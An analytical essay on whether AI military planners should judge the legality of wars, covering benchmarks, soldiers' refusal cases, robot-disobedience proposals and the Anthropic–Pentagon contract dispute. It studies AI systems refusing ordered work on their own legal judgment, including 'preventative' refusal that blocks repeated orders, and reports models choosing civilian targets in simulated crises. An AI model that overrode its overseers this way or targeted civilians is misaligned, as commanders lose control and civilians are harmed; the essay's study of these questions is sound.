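An anonymous user made the answer public by posting a screenshot of it on Reddit's Air Force forum. Straight Arrow News saw the post and contacted a military source with access to GenAI.mil, who reported getting a similar answer. There are two accounts of the assistant calling such a strike illegal, but the quoted wording comes only from the screenshot.

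It was also an easy question. Just Security's *The Law on Targeting Shipwrecked Drug Traffickers* argues that the second strike was unlawful even if the United States was in an armed conflict with the traffickers, because the law protects shipwrecked people who can no longer fight. Above the Law's *Pentagon Unveils New GenAI Platform* (2025) points out that these rules are deliberately simple so that the lowest-ranked soldier can follow them. The user had supplied all the important facts, including that the men were survivors. The Defense Department says that the assistant grounds its answers in Google Search, so the assistant may have drawn on that week's commentary about the real strike.

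The user asked about conduct in war, or *jus in bello*. Whether the United States could lawfully use military force against drug boats at all is a separate and harder question. Anderson and Orpett think the wider campaign raises serious legal concerns of its own, but the user did not ask about it in the reported prompt.

The strike took place three months before GenAI.mil opened, so the site's opinion could not have stopped it. According to The Intercept's *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (2025), the commander, Admiral Frank Bradley, consulted a senior military lawyer before he ordered the second strike. Even if the site had been open, its opinion would have been more advice that he was free to ignore. The department has since added versions of ChatGPT and Grok to the site, as Lopez reports in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*,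 so an officer who disagrees with one model's opinion can ask two others.

### Refusing an unlawful request

Language models usually refuse when a request openly describes a war crime. In *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) wrote 322 prompts that violate the 161 rules in the ICRC's database of customary humanitarian law. One asks how to disguise soldiers as civilians, and another asks whether guards may flog prisoners as a warning to others. Eight models from late 2024 and early 2025 received each prompt once, with no follow-up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused all 322 and GPT-4o refused all but four. Mistral Large did worst, answering 36. Current models would probably do at least as well on prompts this blunt.

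Models handled technical requests less well. One prompt asked for a drone program that would find hospitals and call a function to launch a missile. Some models objected but still returned part of the code. A request for an invasion's fuel schedule is also technical, but it is harder to catch because it has no warning sign as clear as the drone prompt's mention of hospitals.

In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that refused every unlawful prompt, answered only about 66 percent of the harmless ones. A standing instruction that set out what humanitarian law forbids and requires raised this to 94 percent. It also raised the share of unlawful prompts that the model refused with an explanation from 25 to 98 percent. An army would want both improvements in a planner that could stop work, so that it faced fewer wrongful refusals and got reasons for more of the refusals it did face. It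 is unknown whether a similar instruction about *jus ad bellum* would help. The instruction would have to explain what counts as an armed attack, and lawyers disagree about that far more than about whether flogging prisoners is lawful.

*ARMOR 2025* (2026) tests a newer and wider set of models with 519 prompts drawn from American military doctrine, including the law of war and the rules of engagement, which tell troops when and how they may use force. The 21 models varied substantially in how well they followed the doctrine, and the paper reports systematic failures. Doctrine provides a clear answer key, but it reflects one government's positions. If a similar test covered the decision to go to war, a model that applied the ICJ's threshold for an armed attack would be marked wrong, because the Pentagon's manual sets a lower one.

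### Choosing targets in a simulated war

A model that refuses to describe a war crime may still commit one in a simulation. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 act for countries in 90 simulated crises across three regions. The models chose military actions over many turns, and Drinkall counted how often they chose civilian targets. All three models chose some, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 percent. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90.

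Both studies tested GPT-4o. It refused nearly all the unlawful requests in Mavi and colleagues' study, but chose civilian targets in the other study, where it had to manage a conflict. The tests differ too much to compare their figures directly, but the contrast is a reason not to treat good answers about the law as evidence of lawful behaviour. A system that checks legality has to both reach the right view of the war and apply it to a task that nobody has presented as a legal question.

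The models also became more tolerant of civilian harm as the crises went on. Drinkall's average score for this tolerance rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. The scores concern targets and casualties, so a country could have scored perfectly while fighting a war of conquest. Drinkall did not measure whether the models' judgement of the war itself drifted in the same way. If it did, a planner might start out applying the law of self-defence strictly and accept almost anything by the third month.

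*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models to recommend what to do in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. The scenarios included legal problems such as human shields and protected buildings close to military targets. The leading commercial models mostly stayed within the law, while small models meant for battlefield devices had violation rates approaching 70 percent. Models broke the law less often when they reasoned step by step. Performance fell sharply when the researchers withheld information, in stages of up to 80 percent. This matters for a planner that sees only a fuel request and a list of roads, though the details missing from these scenarios were tactical.

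For the largest wars, Li and colleagues deliberately used a single battle with fixed limits of place and time, such as the 1945 Handan campaign from the Chinese civil war, instead of the whole war. This suits a test of tactics, but it tends to leave out who attacked first, what each side demanded and whether talks had failed. Only 19 of the 136 scenarios come from wars between states, where *jus ad bellum* mainly applies. A model could do very well on all 136 without considering whether either army should have been fighting.

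### Following the precedent it receives

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) tested GPT-4o on a legal problem somewhat like the fuel planner's. They gave it the papers from a war-crimes appeal that earlier researchers had put to 31 American federal judges. The case comes from the trial of Momčilo Perišić, the Yugoslav army's chief of staff, who had supported a Bosnian Serb army that was committing atrocities. The appeal depended on whether such support is a crime only if the defendant specifically directed it towards the atrocities.

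The experiment varied the precedent and the defendant's character. The precedent favoured either upholding the conviction or reversing it. The defendant was either a remorseful man who had later worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who mocked the court, a difference that should not affect the legal question. GPT-4o decided the appeal 25 times for each of the four combinations. It tended to follow the precedent, and the defendant's character had no significant effect on its decisions. When the defendant was sympathetic but the precedent favoured upholding the conviction, GPT-4o upheld it every time, while the human judges did so 40 percent of the time.

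Posner and Saran also ran the experiment on six other models, including Gemini 3 Pro. Most of them followed precedent too, though GPT-4.1 at one setting tended to rule against it, and a few responded to the defendant's character. Posner and Saran doubt that GPT-4o was the better judge, partly because law students had decided the case in much the same way. For a legality check, however, following the rules closely is mostly an advantage, because the answer should not depend on how likeable the attacking government is.

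The drawback is that whoever supplies the precedent has a lot of influence over the result. An army could give its planning model the Pentagon's low threshold for an armed attack, and a careful model would apply it. If the army supplied the *Nicaragua* judgment instead, the same model might reach the opposite conclusion about the same border raid, even though it followed its materials both times.

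GPT-4o was also less consistent than its respect for precedent suggests. When Posner and Saran later repeated the 100 decisions with the same settings, it decided 24 of them differently. The task was easier than judging a war. The parties had agreed on the facts, the appeal raised one main legal issue, and the model received the statute, a relevant precedent and a brief from each side. A system judging a war would seldom have agreed facts and might have only one side's brief.

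### The same facts with different countries

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether models can tell a lawful war from an unlawful one. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It uses 61 scenarios in which one country violates international law against another, each run twice, with the two countries' names swapped and nothing else changed. Seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from the United States, Europe and China had to classify the violation, rate its severity or argue for one side. Claude Opus 4.5 then compared each pair of answers and scored the difference in treatment from 0 to 15.

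Every model treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than it treated fictional countries and peaceful pairs such as France and Germany. The gap was smallest for Google's Gemma-4-31B, at 0.50 points, and largest for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B, at 2.11. On average, the models treated China and Taiwan least evenly, followed by Russia and Ukraine. A legality check would most need to be reliable in these disputes.

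Some of this unevenness comes from the models' background knowledge. In 22 percent of the pairs involving rival countries, Qwen3.5-122B rejected the scenario's premise for one country but not the other, for instance by objecting that the events had never happened. Its score improved when the researchers told it to accept the stated facts. Refusals can also make a model look fairer than it is. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest score for rival countries, 2.87, partly because it often refused both versions of a scenario. That even-handedness would be useless to an army, because the model would refuse to help whether the army was invading or being invaded.

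Only five of the 61 scenarios concern the crime of aggression, and the main results pool them with war crimes, genocide and other violations. In every scenario, one country is the wrongdoer. A model that always answered "unlawful" in the same words would therefore look perfectly fair, even though it would also call a country's self-defense unlawful.

*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) uses scenarios in which blame is less clear. Each describes a dispute between two countries, such as one shooting down a military aircraft that the other says had strayed over the border by mistake, and the model must choose which country acted more justifiably. Bladon and Bent tested seven small models before and after post-training, the stage at which a developer turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral about China before post-training and favoured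 it by odds of about 18 to 1 afterwards. In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model in line with its maker's country or region, with Chinese models moving towards China and Western ones away from it.

The result has limits. Only Qwen ended up strongly in favour of China, all seven models are small by current standards, and only 31 of the 79 scenarios produced answers coherent enough for the main analysis. "Justifiable" also means something different from "lawful", as Kosovo shows. Even so, a developer who wanted to add a legality check would probably do so during post-training, the stage at which this bias appeared, and that training could also teach the model to excuse particular countries' wars.

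The language of the question may also affect the answer. France's Mistral model disfavoured France when Bladon and Bent asked in English and favoured it when they asked in French. The comparison is shaky because in English the model gave little weight to either permitted answer. If the effect is real, two allies using the same planner in different languages could get different verdicts on the same war.

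### A test for judgements about going to war

A more direct test would give models past wars to judge. For each war, researchers would prepare a file with the dated events, the evidence for them, the claims both governments made to the Security Council, and what the Council did. They would then make one version with invented names, one with the real names, and one with the real names swapped so that each state takes the other's role. The model would say whether the attacking state was fighting lawfully and give a probability. The main result would be how often the verdict changes when only the names do. Researchers could measure this without knowing the correct verdicts, which is very useful because so few wars have settled ones.

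Suppose a test uses 50 files about wars between two countries, X and Y. Each file has two versions, one in which X attacks Y and one in which Y attacks X. The table gives invented results for one model.

| | Y attacks: model answers "lawful" | Y attacks: model answers "unlawful" |
|---|---|---|
| **X attacks: model answers "lawful"** | 9 files | 11 files |
| **X attacks: model answers "unlawful"** | 3 files | 27 files |

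The verdict changes when the names are changed in 14 of the 50 files, or 28 percent. Some of these changes may be chance, since GPT-4o did not always repeat its decisions in the war-crimes appeal. The researchers would therefore run each file twice with the names unchanged. If the verdict then changes in 6 files, or 12 percent, the names probably explain some but not all of the 14 changes.

The direction of the changes is stronger evidence, because 11 of the 14 changes favour X. If each change were equally likely to favour X or Y, 11 or more would favour X only about 3 percent of the time. Overall, the model approves of X's attack in 20 files and of Y's in 12, although the facts are the same.

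The practical effect of such a bias depends on how low the probability of lawfulness must be before the system refuses. Suppose the model puts the chance that a war is lawful at 55 percent when X attacks and 45 percent when Y does. A system that refuses below 50 percent would help X and refuse Y, while one that refuses only below 25 percent would help both. The test should therefore report the probabilities along with the verdicts.

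Country names can carry relevant information, so a verdict that changes when the names are swapped is not always a sign of bias. If X has bombed Y every year for a decade, a lawyer would want to know that, and the names alone may lead a model to take it into account. The file has to state any history that affects the legal answer and tell the model to rely on it. Some swaps would also be implausible, such as one in which Iran sends aircraft carriers to the American coast. Swapping names works best for wars between neighbours of similar strength, while invented names would work better for the rest.

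A model may also recognise a famous war even when the names are removed. If a file describes a large country that accuses its small, oil-rich neighbour of overproducing, occupies it within two days and annexes it, the war is plainly Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait, and the model may remember how the world judged it. Li and colleagues had the same problem and discarded scenarios that models seemed to have memorised. Researchers could also ask the model at the end which war it thinks the file describes, and report the recognised cases separately.

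Testing for consistency is not enough, because a model that calls every war unlawful would pass. The researchers should therefore ask about both sides of each war. In nearly any war between states, at most one side has a lawful ground for fighting, so a model that calls both sides lawful has almost certainly made a mistake, even if nobody can say which verdict is wrong. A model that calls both unlawful may be right, but one that does so every time would refuse to help a country like Kuwait, which Iraq invaded in 1990. To detect that error, the researchers need to include at least a few wars in which one side was clearly defending itself.

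Another version of the test would leave out one government's claims. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) did something similar when it showed models one country's position and a neutral one in some runs, and rival countries' competing positions in others. With the war files, researchers could remove the defender's letter to the Security Council and count how many "unlawful" verdicts become "lawful". An army's planner would normally see only its own government's case, so this count may matter more than how many verdicts change when the names do.

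In the last step, the researchers would attach the same file to an ordinary request for a fuel schedule, without mentioning the law, and see whether the model produces the schedule. A model that calls a war unlawful whenever asked might still help supply it. The test should also use the version that the army runs, with its instructions and any extra training. Drinkall warns that results from public models do not predict how versions adapted for military use will behave, and this is likely to be true of judgements about going to war too.

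## What the law expects of soldiers, and whether it fits a machine

A model that could judge well whether a war is lawful would still need a rule on whether to act on its judgment. Soldiers are the obvious comparison because they also receive orders in a war that someone else decided to fight. They must refuse some orders, but in most countries, believing that a war is illegal does not give them the right to refuse to fight in it.

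### Orders a soldier must refuse

Under customary law, a soldier must disobey a manifestly unlawful order, such as an order to torture a prisoner. Grimal and Pollard explain in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* that a soldier who obeys such an order is guilty of the crime and cannot use the order as a defence. The word "manifestly" limits the duty to orders that an ordinary person would recognise at once as criminal. The duty is this narrow because most soldiers are not lawyers and a soldier who wrongly refuses can go to prison. In Britain, the maximum sentence for disobeying a lawful command is ten years.

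Armies word the duty differently. Canadian guidance describes a manifestly unlawful act as one that "shocks the conscience of every reasonable, right-thinking person". American and British doctrine mostly distinguishes lawful from unlawful orders. German soldiers need not obey an order that violates human dignity or is of no use for service, so they may have to consider an order's purpose.

Aggression is as grave as any war crime, but an ordinary soldier cannot commit it. Under Article 8 bis of the ICC's statute, only someone in a position to control or direct a state's political or military action can be guilty. In 1948, American judges at Nuremberg similarly acquitted a group of senior German commanders of crimes against peace because the men had carried out Hitler's decisions to go to war but had not shaped them. A driver who takes fuel across the border in an unlawful invasion therefore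 commits no crime by driving.

Courts have concluded from this that if serving in the war is not a crime, the soldier has no legal duty to refuse and must obey the order to deploy. In 2006 Ehren Watada, a first lieutenant in the US Army, refused to go to Iraq because he believed the war was illegal. The military judge would not let him argue the point, since American courts treat the decision to send troops abroad as a political question. His court-martial ended in a mistrial, but he left the army with what Grimal and Pollard describe as the worst administrative discharge an officer can receive. Malcolm Kendall-Smith, a doctor in Britain's Royal Air Force, refused to go to Basra in 2005 and was sentenced to eight months in prison. His judge held that the Security Council had by then authorised the foreign troops' presence, so the legality of the invasion two years earlier did not matter.

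Soldiers who flee abroad have not done much better. André Shepherd, an American helicopter mechanic, deserted in 2007 and applied for asylum in Germany, which turned him down. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2015 that the rules protecting people who refuse military service can cover support staff like him, but only if their work would probably give indispensable support to war crimes. A fuel planner's work is also indirect, so the ruling is a useful precedent for treating logistics as participation. The ruling does not help someone who objects only to the war itself.

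### Objecting to one war

Many countries excuse conscripts who object to all war. Selective conscientious objection, the refusal to serve in a particular war, has much less protection. The US Supreme Court gave its reasons for denying selective objectors an exemption in *Gillette v. United States* (1971). Guy Gillette had refused to report for the draft because he considered the Vietnam War unjust, though he was willing to fight in defence of the United States or in a UN peacekeeping operation. The Court decided his case together with that of Louis Negre, a Catholic soldier who believed his faith required him to distinguish just wars from unjust ones.

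Both men lost, by eight votes to one. Congress had exempted people opposed to "participation in war in any form", and Justice Thurgood Marshall read this as covering only those who object to every war. He also had to explain why the exemption did not discriminate against religions that accept some wars, as Negre's does. He reasoned that an objection to one war can rest on any number of facts and political judgements, and can lapse when events change. Officials would therefore struggle to treat such claims consistently, and might exempt a man with more education or a better lawyer while refusing another with the same objection. Justice William Douglas dissented because he thought the Constitution protected people whose conscience forbids them to fight in a particular war, as well as those who object to all wars.

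Marshall's reasons are mostly about running a fair system, and they do not depend on whether Gillette was right about Vietnam. Some of them weaken when the objector is software. An army could give every copy of a planner the same file, so none would have the advantage of a better lawyer. Consistency would still be a problem, because models do not always repeat their decisions. Marshall's point about changing events applies fully, as Kendall-Smith's case shows.

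### Is it wrong to fight for the wrong side?

Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) defends the law's treatment of soldiers on philosophical grounds. Walzer holds that soldiers on opposite sides are moral equals, with the same right to kill each other, whichever side is the aggressor. Political leaders decide to start wars, and the soldiers who fight in those wars are often conscripts or loyal citizens who know little about the causes and are used to trusting their government. Soldiers also threaten one another by taking up arms, so they lose their immunity from attack and each side may shoot at the other.

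Jeff McMahan argues in *Killing in War* (2009) that people lose their right not to be killed when they are morally responsible for a wrongful threat. Simply posing a threat is not enough. A police officer who draws her gun on a murderer who is attacking someone threatens him, but he gains no right to shoot her in self-defence. On this view, soldiers who defend their country against aggression are not responsible for a wrongful threat, so the invaders wrong them by killing them, even if the invaders attack only military targets.

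McMahan treats the pressure on soldiers and their ignorance as excuses, which reduce the blame for an act without making it right. A conscript who would be shot for deserting has a stronger excuse than a volunteer who can read the newspapers. McMahan also thinks that ignorance should make soldiers more cautious. Usually at most one side in a war is in the right, and sometimes neither is, so a soldier who knows nothing else about his war should think it is probably unjust. But McMahan accepts that the law should treat both sides alike for now, partly because soldiers have no impartial authority to consult. He has proposed a special court to fill that role.

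In *The Crime of Aggression, Humanity, and the Soldier* (2018), Tom Dannenbaum argues that the central wrong of aggression is the killing of people without justification, including the soldiers who resist. The traditional view is that aggression is a crime because it violates another state's sovereignty, which would make it a matter between governments. If Dannenbaum is right, a soldier who refuses to fight in an aggressive war is refusing to do what makes the war criminal, much like a soldier who refuses to shoot prisoners. Dannenbaum takes seriously the uncertainty soldiers face and the need for armies that obey, but he does not think these justify denying protection to people who refuse to fight in criminal wars, and he would grant them asylum.

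Unlike Walzer's soldiers, a planner does not risk its life, and it probably bears no moral responsibility in McMahan's sense. But if McMahan and Dannenbaum are right, the brigades wrong the defenders they kill, whether a person or a machine scheduled the fuel. The people who built, bought and deployed the planner have contributed to that wrong, and most of them have weaker excuses than a conscript. A legality check makes most sense as a limit these people place on their own contribution.

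By McMahan's reasoning about ignorance, a planner that knew only that its army was going to war would start by assuming a less than 50 percent chance that the war was lawful. If its designers considered wrongful refusal and wrongful service equally bad, it would refuse to serve until someone gave it evidence in the war's favour.

### Major Pfaff's refusal

Florian Pfaff, a career officer in the German armed forces, worked on SASPF, a software project that The Week's *A soldier's right to disobey* describes as a program to integrate the forces' computer networks. Like the fuel schedule, the work did not look like a war crime. The invasion of Iraq began on 20 March 2003, and Pfaff's superiors could not guarantee that nobody would use the software to support it. In April he twice refused orders to continue, according to Narr (2006), in *Von der Pflicht zum Frieden und der Freiheit zum Ungehorsam*,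 a pamphlet that a German civil rights committee published to support him.

Germany was not officially fighting in Iraq, and its government had strongly opposed the invasion. But it let American military aircraft fly over its territory, guarded American bases so that the troops stationed there could go to Iraq, and took part in surveillance flights over Turkey. DW's *Court Backs Soldier's Anti-Iraq War Stance* (2005) reports that Pfaff thought his work would add to this support.

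Pfaff then underwent a week of psychiatric examination, which found no illness. His superiors next ordered him to stop checking whether he was taking part in a crime, according to *HU macht Radio* by the Humanistische Union, a civil liberties group that took his side. He refused that order too. In February 2004 a military court demoted him from major to captain. Pfaff appealed, and so did the lawyer for the armed forces, who wanted him dismissed.

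On 21 June 2005 the Federal Administrative Court acquitted Pfaff and restored his rank. The judges relied on Article 4 of the German constitution, which makes freedom of conscience inviolable. Schultz, in *Was the War on Iraq Illegal?*, explains that they asked whether his decision was serious, deep and absolutely binding on him, not whether it was right. They considered what he had said and done before and during the dispute, whether he was credible, and whether he was prepared to accept the consequences. He did not have to oppose all wars, and it did not matter that he had never applied for recognition as a conscientious objector.

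Once the judges had accepted Pfaff's decision as genuine, the army had to offer him other work. Baudisch (2006), in *Germany v. N*, describes this as a right to tasks unrelated to a war that he "reasonably believed to be illegal". On that reading, a soldier with a sincere but absurd belief about a war might get less protection. The judges examined the war at length to show that Pfaff's belief was understandable in an officer without legal training. They found that neither the Security Council's resolutions nor the right of self-defence justified the war, and that Germany's help was also doubtful under the law of neutrality. But they concluded only that the war and Germany's support for it raised "grave concerns" in international law.

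Schultz believes this was the first opinion by any court on the legality of the Iraq war, though the judges gave it in passing. They also listed seven grounds on which a German soldier may, or even must, disobey an order, including that it serves to prepare a war of aggression or that it conflicts with the general rules of international law. Either of these two grounds could have turned the case into a ruling on the war, but the judges did not decide whether either applied to Pfaff. Schultz criticises them for leaving soldiers to make a difficult moral judgement alone. He thinks a clearer legal rule would have been more honest and more helpful.

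The defence ministry responded with guidance for its military lawyers. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Leitfaden der Bundeswehr zum Umgang mit Gewissensentscheidungen* (2006) records questions in which opposition members of parliament quoted the guidance, along with the government's answers. In the quoted passages, ministry officials wrote that only people with influence over political decisions can violate the ban on force, and that soldiers with legal doubts must be guided by their employer's view of the law. The government replied that its critics had taken the passages out of context and that the guidance went on to discuss decisions of conscience in detail. It would not say whether the Iraq war was lawful, because international lawyers disagreed. Humanistische Union's *Ein Ministerium windet sich* reports that the ministry also objected that no competent international body had made a binding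 finding on the war.

In a January 2025 decision, Germany's Federal Court of Justice raised the possibility that even the right to refuse all armed service on grounds of conscience might lapse when the country itself is under attack. Humanistische Union's *Kriegsdienstverweigerung kein Grundrecht wie jedes andere auch* discusses the decision.

A legality check cannot copy the Pfaff judgment, which protected a refusal without settling whether the war was lawful, although that approach would suit wars whose legality is disputed. The German judges could examine Pfaff's sincerity because he had a life outside the dispute and something to lose. A language model can write a moving account of its moral objections, but with different instructions it can defend the war just as movingly. Pfaff could be wrong about the law and still deserve his acquittal because the court was protecting his conscience.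 If a model has no conscience to protect, nothing justifies a mistaken refusal, and a planner that is wrong about the law has failed at its job.

### The usual objections, applied to software

People who oppose letting soldiers judge wars often argue that soldiers know too little, because governments hold intelligence they cannot share with every officer. This objection is stronger for software. Pfaff had followed months of public debate, and he could question his superiors and notice that they had no good answer. An AI planner on a closed network may have only the operation order. It probably has more legal knowledge than most soldiers, but that does not help much when the dispute is about facts, such as who fired first.

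Selective refusal could also weaken civilian control. An army that can decline wars it dislikes has a veto over an elected government's foreign policy, and its officers may start to want power over other decisions. Supporters of selective objection reply that when one person steps aside, as Pfaff did, someone else can do the work, so the policy is not vetoed. Software has no faction of officers behind it and no interest in seizing power. But when an AI planner refuses, a whole army may lose a capability because of choices a developer made during training, and voters had no more say in those choices than in the private views of generals.

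Discipline matters because soldiers depend on each other under fire, and one refusal can encourage more. A commander also cannot plan around people who may not turn up. Software has some advantages here. It has no morale for another program's refusal to damage, and an army can test it before a war, which is hard to do with a soldier's conscience. But a test is only useful if it predicts what the planner will do in a war. The army could also keep enough trained staff to schedule fuel by hand if the planner refused.

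The threat of punishment discourages soldiers from refusing merely because the war is inconvenient, but it also deters soldiers who would be right to refuse. It makes a refusal more convincing too, and the German judges counted Pfaff's readiness to accept the consequences in his favour. Software faces no such pressure. Grimal and Pollard concede that a robot would hardly care about losing leave or pay, and that the simple answer to wrongful disobedience is to reprogram it. Because the system loses nothing by refusing, its refusal is not evidence that it had a good reason, and an army would have to look at its record on earlier cases instead. A government could penalise the developer for mistaken refusals, but a company that fears for its contracts might then build a planner that never refuses.

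One of the better reasons for letting soldiers refuse is moral injury, the lasting distress of people who have taken part in something they believe was wrong. There is no good evidence that an AI planner suffers this when it schedules fuel for an invasion. If future systems turned out to have something like a conscience, we would need to reconsider whether to let them refuse and whether anyone should make them serve at all.

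Moral injury still matters for the people who work with the software. A warning from the planning software might give an officer the evidence he needs to refuse, as Pfaff did, or it might make him feel worse about carrying on. Automation could also make human refusals rarer. Pfaff could object because the army needed a person for his job, and each human planner or analyst whom software replaces is one fewer person a government must persuade to take part in its war. Probably the strongest argument for a legality check is that it would restore some of the restraint that automation removes. But that restraint was never very strong, since neither Pfaff nor Watada had any visible effect on the war in Iraq.

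### Robots that disobey

Grimal and Pollard argue that a future "embodied artificial intelligence", such as a robot or weapons platform that can make complex decisions, should be able to refuse orders. They note that human soldiers refuse orders to deter a perceived wrong, to follow their conscience or to avoid harm to themselves. Arguably only the first reason applies to a machine, but it could help people with the other two, for instance by analysing an order and advising the person who has to carry it out. It would also have no fear of a court-martial or of comrades' contempt, which can make soldiers hesitate to refuse.

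Their robot would first check that an order is authentic. It would then check whether the target is military, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether the attackers have taken all practicable precautions. If the order passes, the robot would compare it with the customs of war, the relevant treaties and the army's own rules, and look for signs that the person giving it is acting out of revenge or fear. These checks would continue while the robot carried out the order.

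A robot could respond to an order that fails a check in three ways. In passive refusal, it reports the problem and lets the commander give a similar order again. In active refusal, it rejects the order but remains open to similar ones, and in preventative refusal it blocks those as well. Passive refusal is close to a warning, but Grimal and Pollard choose it for nuclear weapons, where a wrong order would do the most damage, because they want humans to keep control of strategic decisions.

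They expressly leave *jus ad bellum* out of their nuclear example, but their test could easily extend to it. The UN Charter is a treaty, so a robot that compared its orders with every relevant treaty would have to check whether the war violated Article 2(4). They also insist that a robot must not follow a military manual that contradicts a treaty, and they cite the American attempt under President George W. Bush to narrow the definition of torture. If the same principle applied to the Charter, a government's legal opinion could not settle for the robot whether the war was lawful.

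The test also treats an order's consistency with national policy as a reason to follow it. That would also transfer badly to *jus ad bellum*, because an order to invade a neighbour will nearly always be consistent with the policy of the government that gave it. Grimal and Pollard's advice to run the checks as high up the chain of command as possible fits better, because the people at the top decide whether to go to war and are the ones who can be guilty of aggression.

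They compare robot refusal with an aircraft's anti-stall system, which corrects the pilot's mistakes. As they acknowledge in a footnote, a faulty system of this kind led to the grounding of every Boeing 737 Max in 2019. The whole fleet carried the same software, which was meant to prevent accidents. In two crashes that killed 346 people, it responded to false sensor readings by pushing the nose down, against the pilots' correct judgment.

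### When every copy refuses

An army that loses one objector can usually give the work to someone else. It could not do this so easily if every planner were a copy of the same model. Suppose 1,000 soldiers are serving in a lawful war and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it is unlawful. If they make their mistakes independently, about 100 will refuse, almost certainly between 70 and 130. Now suppose 1,000 copies of one planner do the same work from the same file, with a 10 percent chance that they all make this mistake. The average is still 100 refusals, but there is a 90 percent chance that none refuses and a 10 percent chance that they all do.

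Copies of a model are much more likely than soldiers to fail together, although soldiers influence each other and copies can receive different documents or give different answers to the same question. Most armies could cope with losing 100 clerks, but a country that lost every planner on the first morning of an invasion might lose the war.

Agreement among copies of a model is also weaker evidence than agreement among soldiers. If most of 1,000 soldiers independently concluded that a war was unlawful, their government would have a reason to think again. But when 1,000 copies of a model reach that conclusion from the same file, the government has only one opinion, much as American analysts had only one source when several reports repeated Curveball's story.

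Simultaneous refusal would also give a legality check its power. If the verdict is correct, an aggressor without a second supplier loses all its AI planners at once, which no lone objector could achieve.

Both sides in a war might use the same model, especially one that anyone can download. If it wrongly judged both sides' wars unlawful, it would refuse to help either. This equal refusal would favour the army that relied less on the software or already had forces across the border. More probably, each copy would receive mainly its own government's evidence and judge its own side to be the victim, so the check would stop neither army.

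Using several models would reduce the risk of a shared mistake. Suppose an army has three, each of which wrongly classifies 10 percent of lawful wars as unlawful and correctly classifies 80 percent of unlawful ones. If their errors are independent and all three must agree before a refusal, they would wrongly refuse 0.1 percent of lawful wars, but would refuse only about 51 percent of unlawful ones. If two of the three are enough, those figures rise to about 3 percent and 90 percent. Real models would do worse, because they are trained on much of the same text and the same staff would choose which documents all three received.

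## Who would have the authority to decide

An AI planner that does not judge whether the war is lawful needs a verdict from someone else, and running several models does not supply one. The verdict could come from the government fighting the war, the company that built the model, a court or legislature, or an international body. They know different things, answer to different people and have different reasons to favor one verdict. In 2026 the US government and one of its AI suppliers went to court over the related question of who decides what an army may do with a model.

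### Anthropic and the Pentagon

By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for military work allowed uses of Claude that its policy for ordinary customers did not, including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Neither prohibition concerned whether a war was lawful, so an officer could have used Claude to schedule fuel deliveries for an illegal invasion without breaching either.

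The argument began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses", according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. In a memo on 9 January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that the department had 180 days to do this. The memo also required the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which Tillipman thinks could cover a model's trained refusals as well as contract terms.

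Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He defended the limit on weapons on the grounds that Claude was not yet reliable enough.

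On 27 February, the day of President Trump's order to stop using Claude, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He signed the formal designation on 3 March under two laws. The next morning Emil Michael, the official who had written the memorandum justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said the two sides were "very close".

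Michael claimed in his memorandum that Anthropic wanted an "approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that he was referring to a December 2025 meeting where the company's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other control over operations.

Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports in the court record that the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. This is the closest the dispute came to the lawfulness of using force. But the San Francisco record does not show whether the executive was worried about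 the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the work, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The designation before her rested on a 2010 law about sabotage by an "adversary", and she found that Anthropic did not fit the definition. But she wrote that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes, so the ruling gave Anthropic no right to keep its limits in a contract.

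The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049. This designation relied on a 2018 law that covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the law does not require a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had argued that it cannot reach into a deployed model. The majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old ones for ever.

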